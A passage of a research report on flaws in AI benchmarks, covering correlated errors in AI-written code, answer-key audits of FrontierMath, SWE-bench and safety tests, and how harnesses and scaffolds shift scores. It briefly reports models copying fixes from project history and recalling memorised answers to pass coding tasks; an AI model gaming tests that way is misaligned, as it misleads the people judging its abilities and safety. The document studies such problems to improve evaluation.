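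*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the programming language gave little protection. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points where the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

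Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three. However, one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for 218 of that 387. Voting worked well when the other two programs could outvote a bad one, but when two programs in a group shared the circle mistake, the vote was wrong too. The study is a preprint that still awaits peer review, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out.

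A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result when it tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting gave 24% of the gain expected from independent failures. Varying the prompt or programming language made much less difference than varying the model. The best pair of models did slightly worse than the best single model.

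If two testers ask the same AI model to write their harnesses, the harnesses will therefore probably share many faults. A similar problem affects tests that use a model as the judge. *VibeCheck* (2026) compared AI coding tools as reviewers of software tests and warns that tools built on the same model may agree because of that model's tendencies, whether or not its judgements are right.

Benchmark implementations can also fail together because their developers often copy each other on purpose. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, for example, match new implementations to the original results, so the new versions are careful copies and therefore poor independent checks. Separate implementations also follow the same benchmark paper, so they face the same gaps in its description.

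The first model can allow for this. If half of the error variance of the ten separate tools is common to them all, the typical error of their average is 4.3 points instead of 1.8. That is still lower than the 5.1 points from a single shared tool, but it is a much smaller improvement for ten times the programming.

### When the better tool makes the group's answer worse

Testers may give up independence even if it is valuable. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study a comparable choice in hiring. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas if it had made its own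 ranking, it would have assessed the remaining candidates independently.

The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings put different people first, the person at the top of either list is better on average than the person second on that list. Second, the firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then less likely to have taken the best person. Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

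The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a firm's own ranking. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm would rather rank candidates itself. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm does equally well either way. By the second condition, a firm that ranks candidates itself does worse if its rival uses the algorithm than if its rival doesn't. So at this point, either choice leaves the firm worse off than if neither firm used the algorithm. If the algorithm improves very slightly more, both firms adopt it, and both are still worse off than before it existed.

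The loss from sharing is small in most of the numerical examples. With three candidates, sharing lowers total value by about 4% in one version of the model. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Sharing does no harm in one standard model of ranking errors, and Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm does better by using the same list as the first. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in a related hiring market, but leaves the original model as an open question.

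The theorem doesn't apply directly to AI testing, because the firms compete for people who can each take only one job, while ten testers can all measure the same model. But the variance model can reproduce the conflict between a choice that is best for each and a result that is worse for everyone. Suppose, as before, that a private tool has a typical error of 8 points and the shared tool has 5.8. Every tester gets a more accurate score by switching, but the average of ten scores has a typical error of 5.1 points if everyone switches and 2.5 if nobody does. The loss falls on the readers who combine the scores, so the testers have little reason to prevent it.

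This example again assumes that the private tools have independent errors. If half of their error variance is common to all of them, their average is off by 5.9 points, and everyone is better off sharing. The experiments on separately written programs are a reason to worry less about shared tools, because they suggest that private tools also have errors in common, which averaging doesn't remove.

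### Standardise, or keep several versions?

The people who build shared tools mostly want more standardisation. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), who introduced HAL in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, write that evaluation infrastructure "must be standardized rather than repeatedly reimplemented". They argue that nobody can fairly compare models without common software. Only two of the nine benchmarks they chose had earlier results for four or more of their models with the same scaffold. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. Building HAL also led them to find and fix bugs in packages that other people use.

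One error that Kapoor and colleagues found supports both sides. The official code for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included an agent whose examples contained questions from the test. They noticed this in their logs and withdrew the results, as the detection model predicts. But they had already paid for the runs, and the error affected them because they had used the official code.

Abbas and colleagues, who maintain Inspect Evals, also want common infrastructure with steady funding. They argue that incomplete papers and faulty original code create problems too large for any one organisation. They would also like a shared database of trusted test logs, so that organisations don't pay to repeat each other's runs. But somebody who reuses a log won't notice if a fresh run would give a different score, so the database could lower p in the second model.

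Other fields provide some support for standardising. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reports that results for models of satellite and map data disagree even on the same benchmarks. It attributes this to the lack of a common harness and recommends that every developer run the same one, following the example of LM Eval.

Abbas and colleagues warn that their own proposal could lead to "evaluation monocultures", in which everybody runs the same tests and misses the same abilities, as well as the "single points of failure" mentioned in section 1. They add that pressure to standardise might discourage people from inventing better methods.

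The case for keeping several versions comes mostly from work on software in general. Ron and colleagues consider N-version programming useful even though the versions fail together too often, and coding agents have made extra versions much cheaper to produce than they were in 1986. For AI tests, the most promising use of a second version is probably to flag possible errors. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed by more than a set amount. Swedish railways used a similar pair around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the results differed. A tester could likewise run two implementations and, before publishing, read the log for every question on which they disagree.

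If testers used different tools, they could look for errors where the results disagree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own software with HELM, a framework from Stanford University, question by question. The two agree closely on some benchmarks, including the school-mathematics test GSM8K, but disagree substantially on others. *SafetyRepro* (2026) finds that the default settings of LM Eval, HELM and Inspect are not equivalent on alignment benchmarks, although the three may have drawn different questions, which could explain some of the gap. Testers can't tell from a disagreement alone which version is wrong, or whether either is. Two reasonable prompts can produce different results, so a tester who investigates every disagreement may spend a lot of time on harmless ones.

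The two positions are partly compatible. A field could share one framework for everyday work and pay for a second implementation of the few tests that decide whether a developer releases a model. But money spent on the second implementation is not available to maintain the shared framework, which is already short of funding. The positions also lead to different expectations about what people will find when they examine shared tools.

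| Evidence | Expected if standardising works well | Expected if several versions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| How long faults last | less time in popular tools than in obscure ones | years even in popular tools, if the fault raises no error |
| Who finds them | ordinary users, in the course of their work | people who recompute results with separate code |
| Why implementations disagree | mostly arbitrary settings that a common standard would fix | often a real fault in one of them |
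| What happens when a shared part fails | one quick warning and repair for everybody | several organisations suffer before anyone notices |

Neither approach helps much with a wrong answer key, because even ten independent implementations of WMDP would share it. Someone has to check the questions to find such errors.

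## Audits of the questions and tasks

Auditors have checked the questions and answer keys of many well-known benchmarks. They found error rates from about 5% to nearly 60%, but these rates are hard to compare because the auditors chose questions in different ways and counted different things as errors. A random sample of questions gives an estimate for the whole benchmark, but an error rate found among questions that models often fail applies only to those questions.

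### Virology and Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU is a general-knowledge benchmark with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues checked a sample by hand and released the corrected version as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, but in virology they found errors in 57% of the questions they analysed. A reader who knew only the overall rate would have had little reason to distrust scores in virology, which is probably the MMLU subject closest to biosecurity. Some models' scores also changed noticeably on the corrected questions.

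Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company, collected from experts. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, ran its agent on the chemistry and biology questions and noticed mistakes in the benchmark's answers. FutureHouse concluded that published evidence contradicted about 29% of those answers. Scale AI did its own checks and revised the benchmark's paper to put the error rate at 18%.

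Some of the gap may come from what each side counted as an error. The explanation for one answer relied on the claim that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand. According to the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, people introduced snakeflies there, but the insects did not become established. That contradicts the explanation, but the answer may still be right.

Even 18% is a lot for a test written by experts, and the way the makers chose the questions probably contributed. They accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a good model will usually fail a question whose answer key is wrong. As an invented example, suppose 3% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and the models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly. If the filter keeps all of the faulty questions but only a fifth of the sound ones, the share with a wrong key rises from 3% to 13%. Any test that selects for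 difficulty will tend to accumulate errors in this way unless reviewers remove them.

### FrontierMath's rising error rate

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that can each take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, a research institute, developed it with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to part of it. Mathematicians reviewed each problem before release. Epoch AI also had a random subsample reviewed a second time, and about one problem in 20 needed correcting, though later estimates were much higher.

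| Date | Basis of the estimate | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| At release | second reviews of a random subsample | about 5% |
| October 2025 | Epoch's recollection of its estimate at release | 7% |
| October 2025 | known errors not yet corrected | 2% |
| October 2025 | cautious assumption for a forecast | 10% |
| May 2026 | problems flagged in an AI-assisted review | about 33% |
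| June 2026 | problems corrected or removed | 42% |

The three figures for October 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). The May figure comes from a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, in which Epoch promised a thorough human review before any new scores. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 after that review, or 147 out of 350, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The share of problems corrected or removed was slightly lower in Tier 4, the hardest set (19 of 50), than in the other three tiers (128 of 300).

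Bad luck in the random subsample probably does not explain the first estimate. If 42% of problems were faulty, a sample of 20 would contain one error or none about once in 3,000 tries, and the same error rate in a larger sample would be even less likely. The problem set has changed since then, and the two reviews may have used different standards. But if both figures describe roughly the same problems, the second reviewers found only about one error in eight. That would not be very surprising, since a reader can follow a long, plausible solution without noticing a small mistake.

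The low estimates also affected Epoch's forecasts. In October 2025 it pooled its runs of many models and found that 165 of 290 problems (57%) had been solved at least once. It estimated that these models would solve at most 70%, however many times they were run. Epoch attributed 10 of the remaining 30 percentage points to faulty problems and concluded that about 20% of FrontierMath was probably too hard for the models. With 42% of problems faulty, errors could explain all 30 points, but we can't tell how many they do explain, because models may have solved some problems despite a fault.

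Correcting the problems raised scores "across the board" but left the rankings similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This is the pattern expected under the first model in section 3, where a shared error affects every AI model about equally. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the leader on the corrected version, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, well above the supposed limit of 70%. Both a better model and a better answer key contributed to the difference.

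An earlier correction favoured some models over others. The January 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes errors in two problems. One had a faulty grader, and when Epoch re-graded the stored answers, only versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained credit. The other had a faulty problem statement, so Epoch needed new answers, but it re-ran the problem only for models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4.

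### SWE-bench Verified and the 59.4%

Each task in SWE-bench gives a model a description of a real fault in an open-source program. The model changes the code without seeing the tests that will be run on it. Some of these tests check that the fault is gone, and others check that everything else still works. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI paid engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Developers then reported scores on these 500 tasks, called SWE-bench Verified, with most major model releases.

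OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

It would be easy to come away thinking that 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified is broken. In fact, 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, which is 16.4% of the 500. This is a minimum, because the auditors didn't examine the other 362 tasks. If a share f of those tasks is also faulty, the rate for the whole benchmark is

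(82 + 362f)/500.

The total is 20% if f is 5%, and 31% if f is 20%. It would reach 59.4% only if the tasks that o3 solves reliably were faulty as often as the tasks it doesn't, which is very unlikely for faults that make a task harder.

In about 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One task, from a Python tool called pylint, is to change how the tool draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs together. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

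The sample was much less suited to finding tests that are too easy. If a test accepts bad solutions, o3 will probably pass it consistently, and the task will never reach the auditors. Boxi Yu and colleagues looked for this fault in *UTBoost* (2025), using a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. They found that 26 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks (5.2%) had too few tests, as did 7.7% of the tasks in the smaller SWE-bench Lite. Across the two sets, 345 solutions that had passed were wrong. Correcting the results affected 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard and changed 11 rankings. If none of these 26 tasks is among OpenAI's 82, at least 108 of the 500 Verified tasks are faulty, or about 22%.

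OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This makes results on the unfair tests even harder to interpret, because a model that remembers the original code may pass a test that it would usually fail if it had to guess the name of a hidden function. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter called `edit_only` and the software version that introduced it, although only the tests, and not the description, required that parameter.

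OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro. It had found much less contamination in Pro, but it had not yet examined Pro's tasks as closely as Verified's.

### Thirty percent of SWE-bench Pro

Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice. The audit covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which come from the histories of software projects and are meant to be longer and more realistic than Verified's. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways.

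In one review, AI agents that could run the tests and read the surrounding code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task and were supposed to form their own view before reading the agents' analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%). OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

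The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the two reviews agreed in 74% of cases. OpenAI's figure measures agreement on the kind of fault, such as a strict test or a vague description, not on whether a task was broken. OpenAI also writes that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 flagged tasks, yet it counts only 249 of them as broken. The count must therefore depend on something besides the most common label, perhaps the severity ratings.

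Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed. If 5% of those are broken, the 22 extra tasks would add three percentage points to either estimate. The choice of tasks is still much less of a problem here than in the audit of Verified, because the filter covered the whole benchmark, not only tasks that one model had failed.

Models' scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score is hard to reconcile with the audit if "broken" means impossible to pass. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Even with the agents' count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them.

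Tests that check too little explain some of these passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%. That leaves at least 36 tasks that the model passed despite a test or description that should have made passing harder. The model may have guessed what the tests checked for, or the engineers may have called some tasks broken that were unfair but still possible. The model may also have found the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June because some models copied the fix from the project's stored history.

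When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another test, DeepSWE, the order of its index changed. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. This is some evidence of how much one benchmark can influence a ranking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the broken tasks, because Artificial Analysis replaced the whole test.

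Other organisations had adopted SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety reports scores on a public dashboard, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center checked its setup by reproducing OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.4. This is a good check on the software, but it can't reveal a faulty task, because both organisations ran the same tasks.

### What a flawed coding test does to a safety judgment

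OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Coding tests are relevant to it because a model that can do software engineering alone might also be able to speed up AI research or act without supervision. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it presented the benchmark as one way to track models' autonomy, then a risk category in the framework. In the February 2026 audit, OpenAI still calls tracking and forecasting these abilities an important part of the framework. In the later audit, it warns that faulty tests can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to release.

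OpenAI doesn't name any decision that a faulty task changed, and a coding score is only one of several pieces of evidence. But impossible tasks would still lower that score. If they make up 16.4% of the total, a model that solves 90% of the sound tasks scores 75.2%, and a model that solves all of them scores 83.6%. Someone watching the scores might think that progress had slowed or that the model still had a lot to learn, when no solvable tasks were left. The best published scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and this slowdown led OpenAI to re-examine the tasks.

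Lenient tests and memorized answers make a model look more capable than it is. When the test measures a dangerous ability, this is usually the safer mistake, because it leads the developer to add safeguards too early. In a test of safeguards, an inflated score is the riskier mistake, because a scorer that counts some harmful answers as refusals makes a model look safe to release. To judge the damage, a reader therefore needs to know the error rate, which way the errors push the score, and whether a high score indicates safety or danger.

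SWE-bench Pro had some errors that raised scores and others that lowered them. These may partly cancel out in the average, but the score would still be unreliable because the balance will change as models improve. A model that gets better at guessing what a strict test requires will gain points without getting better at software engineering.

### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

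Having five engineers read every task is expensive, so some auditors use statistics to decide which questions to read. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) borrows methods that examiners have long used on school and university tests. These methods need only a table with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for right or wrong.

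Truong and colleagues begin with the common practice of reporting a model's average score. If the average contains everything the answers can tell us about a model's ability, then the answers must follow what statisticians call the Rasch model. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. An abler model then has a better chance on every question. Take any two questions, j and k. Once ability is fixed, the answers to them are independent, so any correlation between them across models must come from differences in ability. Since the chance of success on both questions rises with ability, the correlation can't be negative. A question that correlates negatively with the others breaks this rule and deserves a look.

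Suppose, for example, that the answer key contains a common mistake. Weak models make the same mistake and get the point, while strong models answer correctly and are marked wrong. Models that get the point on this question would then tend to do worse on the rest of the test.

Truong and colleagues use three statistics to find bad questions. Item–total correlation compares success on one question with the total score. Tetrachoric correlation compares two questions at a time. It assumes that an answer is right when a hidden continuous score crosses a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the two questions' hidden scores. Truong and colleagues average these correlations over all the pairs that include a given question. The scalability coefficient adds up a question's covariances with all the others and compares the total with what chance would produce. The three statistics flagged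 somewhat different questions, and none found all the bad ones.

For each of nine benchmarks, experts then read the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. The share was lower on the other eight. None of these figures is a benchmark's overall error rate, because the method picks the worst-looking questions.

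The most striking result came from GSM8K, the school-mathematics benchmark, where the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second-best after the questions were revised. The benchmark's error rate is unclear. Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work gives the rate as 5%, or 88 questions, but 88 of the 997 questions analyzed is 8.8%. That count includes only ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. When Truong and colleagues also looked for scoring faults, they found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100. Of these, 28 had scoring faults, one was ambiguous, and one had a wrong key.

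Most of the faults among those 100 questions were in the scoring, not the questions themselves. The results came from HELM, whose scorer took the last number in a model's reply as its answer. In one case, it marked "$7" right and "$7.00" wrong. DeepSeek-R1's low rank may well have been mostly due to how it wrote its numbers.

The method can't identify impossible tasks, which is a serious weakness for difficult safety tests. If every model fails a task, its scores are all zeros and have no correlation with scores on other tasks. The method also needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, and few safety tests have public results for that many. They also warn that good questions can correlate negatively with each other when a benchmark measures several abilities.

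### When the auditor is a model

AI agents can check more tasks than people have time to read. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They chose benchmarks that developers had used in recent model releases and others from a leading machine-learning conference, excluding any that depended on subjective judgement. One agent gathered each task's files. Another, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, looked for faults in the instructions, environment and scoring, and rated each as major or minor. Major faults, such as contradictory instructions, make a task unsolvable.

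| Type of benchmark | Benchmarks | Tasks | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medical | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Multimodal | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |
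| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% |

Safety tests fared worst, with about half of their faults in the scoring. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tests' reliance on models as judges and on complicated marking rules. Mathematics tests fared best, since their answers are usually numbers that a program can check.

The reliability of these figures depends on how often the auditor was right. People checked 56 of its major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks and fully agreed with 73% of them, and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% rate also applied to safety tests, and each faulty task had only one major finding, the 42.2% would fall to about 31%. But faulty safety tasks had 1.8 major findings on average, so many would still be faulty if one finding were mistaken.

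The auditor also missed some known faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line tasks, had proposed repairs for 21 faults in 18 tasks. Without seeing those repairs, the auditor clearly found 14 of the faults and partly found another three. It also flagged the pylint and SymPy tasks that OpenAI had used as examples. Wang and colleagues report that it didn't search the web or read the projects' histories, though they can't fully rule out that some of this material was in the model's training data.

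The large audit read only the task files. On eight benchmarks, Wang and colleagues also gave the auditor records of models attempting the tasks, and it found more major faults. Only about half of the major faults it found with the records had also counted as major when it read the files alone. An auditor with these records may blame the task whenever a model fails, and removing failed tasks always raises scores. When Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some rankings changed. They tested statistically whether the extra findings simply followed the models' failures and concluded that they did not. Human reviewers also fully agreed with 23 of 25 major findings sampled from SWE-bench Verified.

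People take part in all these checks on the auditor, but they mostly read what it has flagged, which shows how often it raises false alarms. To learn how much it misses, someone has to read a random sample of the tasks it passed, or compare its findings with faults that other people found independently, as Wang and colleagues did. OpenAI did not have people review the 445 SWE-bench Pro tasks that its filter passed. Truong and colleagues found that OpenAI's model o1 was right 98% of the time when it called a GSM8K question invalid, but that figure does not cover the questions it called valid.

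A model, or at least its developer, may also have an interest in the audit's result. Claude was auditing tests that people use to compare it with its rivals, and OpenAI's agents were auditing a test on which OpenAI reports scores. There is no sign that this affected either audit. Repeating part of the work with another developer's model would be an obvious precaution, although the coding experiments in section 3 suggest that the two models would still make some of the same mistakes.

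Human experts also miss faults. Three engineers had approved every task in SWE-bench Verified, and mathematicians had reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, but later, more intensive reviews found many faults in both. Models helped with the later FrontierMath review, and in SWE-bench Pro the engineers found more faults than the agents did. Combining human experts and models seems to work better than using either alone.

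### Safety tests have had less human checking

The most thorough of these audits are of coding and mathematics tests. OpenAI had at least five engineers read each suspect SWE-bench task, and Epoch reviewed all of FrontierMath. For safety tests, the broadest evidence is the 42.2% figure from Wang and colleagues, which comes from one model reading task files. There is no separate figure for how often the model was right about safety tests. Only 22 of the 168 benchmarks in that study were safety sets, as was only one of the nine that Truong and colleagues studied.

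AIR-Bench has 5,693 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. One of its original authors reviewed the suspicious prompts, so the reviewer knew the test well but was not independent of it. Some prompts lost their connection to safety when somebody rewrote them in slang. One is a request, in broad Australian slang, for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". It is meant to test whether the model will produce a negative stereotype, but models that didn't know "bird" can mean a woman wrote stories about birds and scored better. Other prompts were cut off in the middle, and the marking was strict for some requests and very lax for others.

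WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge quiz from section 1, has a different weakness. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that models could often answer its biology questions correctly without reading them, by using clues in the answer options. They made a harder version that leaves out the questions most vulnerable to this. Even if the answer keys for those questions were correct, a developer that removes dangerous knowledge from a model and then tests it on the original set could wrongly conclude that the knowledge is still there.

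EVMbench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, tests whether models can find, repair and exploit flaws in programs that run on blockchains. OpenZeppelin, a security company that sells audits of such programs, reviewed the benchmark and disputed some of the vulnerabilities it treats as real. The company has the right expertise, but it also benefits if customers conclude that AI models and AI benchmarks still need human experts. Other specialists could settle the matter by trying to exploit the disputed flaws.

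Checking some important safety tests by hand would not take very long. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so five reviewers for each would mean 200 reviews, compared with the 1,430 that OpenAI commissioned for SWE-bench Pro. A single bad task also moves the Cybench score by 2.5 percentage points. Biology questions are harder to check because fewer people are qualified. A public correction may also reveal the right answer to a question chosen because it was close to dangerous knowledge.

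## Experiments that change the test software and keep the model fixed

Researchers test how much a benchmark's software affects scores by giving the same model the same questions through different software and comparing the results. They need these experiments because reading the questions reveals nothing about the code that presents them and marks the answers. If the scores differ by more than the model's results normally vary from run to run, the software is responsible.

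### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, then the top model, had a far lower MMLU score there than in the paper that introduced the model. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company's staff investigated by running several models through three implementations of MMLU: the original code from the benchmark's creators, Stanford's HELM, and LM Eval, which the leaderboard used.

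| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B came first in LM Eval and third in the other two. LM Eval scored the strongest model about 15 points lower than the other two did, and the weakest 7 to 10 points higher. Guessing would score about 25%. This kind of error doesn't cancel out when people compare models, unlike the shared error in the first model in section 3.

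The prompts were nearly the same. All three implementations showed the model five solved examples first. The original code and HELM began with a line naming the subject. LM Eval left out that line and added the word "Choices" above the options.

The scoring differed more. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and treated the most probable one as the model's answer. HELM marked an answer correct only if what the model would write next was the right letter. LM Eval compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including both the letter and its text.

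Suppose the right answer is B, and the model's most likely next words are "Zygote", with a probability of 0.30, B with 0.20 and A with 0.15. The original code compares only the answer letters, so it picks B and marks the model right. HELM takes "Zygote" as the model's answer and marks it wrong. LM Eval compares complete answers, each made up of a letter and its text. If the model would follow B with B's text 50% of the time, and A with A's text 90% of the time, B's complete answer has a probability of 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 and A's has 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135. LM Eval therefore picks A and marks the model wrong.

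Hugging Face thought none of the three methods was clearly best. Comparing only the four letters shows more of a model's knowledge, but it may raise weak models' scores too much by ruling out every invalid answer. It also requires probabilities that companies with closed models don't always provide.

However, part of the gap came from a fault. Users in a discussion on Hugging Face's site traced LLaMA's low scores to how LM Eval split the prompt and answer into tokens, which put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. Two pull requests corrected the code, and users reported that the scores then looked normal. The published figures don't show how many of the 15 points came from the fault and how many from the choice of scoring method.

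The confusion continued even after standard software was available. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompting. The Stanford group published results using one simple set of prompts, along with every prompt and answer, so that outsiders could check them.

### Libraries, scaffolds and providers

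Small changes in wording seem to matter less for current models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* looked at how four libraries run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. The libraries differ in their instructions and default temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words.

| Library | Default temperature | Instruction to the model |
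|---|---|---|
| LM Eval | 0.0 | think step by step |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | 0.5 | think step by step, then end with "Answer:" and a letter |
| Groq's openbench | 0.5 | end with "Answer:" and a letter |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 1.0 | give the final answer as a letter |

Epoch AI then varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, on GPQA Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. It found that the differences were not statistically significant. Six points is only 12 questions, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these settings matter on this benchmark, although the test is small enough that a real effect of two or three points could go undetected. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* instead reports the range as the effect of the configuration.

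The choice of scaffold has a much larger effect on agents. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the open model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on the same benchmark, with three models and two scaffolds. With nothing changed, a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

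A low score with a simple scaffold may still be correct. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading commercial product, such as Claude Code, for finding out what the best systems can do. Using a leading product seems more suitable for tests of dangerous abilities, because an attacker can choose the scaffold too. But a tester who adapts the scaffold to each model may end up tuning the scaffold to the test.

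For open models, the company that hosts the model can affect scores even more. Epoch ran the same models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and averaged four runs for each. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with two of 15 providers and below 40% with two others. Most of the causes Epoch found were faults. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty or unfinished replies, or cut replies off at a lower limit than advertised. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed equally well at the "low", "medium" and "high" levels.

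The lowest scores are probably lower than a careful tester would publish. In this experiment, Epoch retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, but for its regular results it normally clears all errors first. However, an unfinished reply or a missing reasoning setting may not produce an error message, as a rejected request does.

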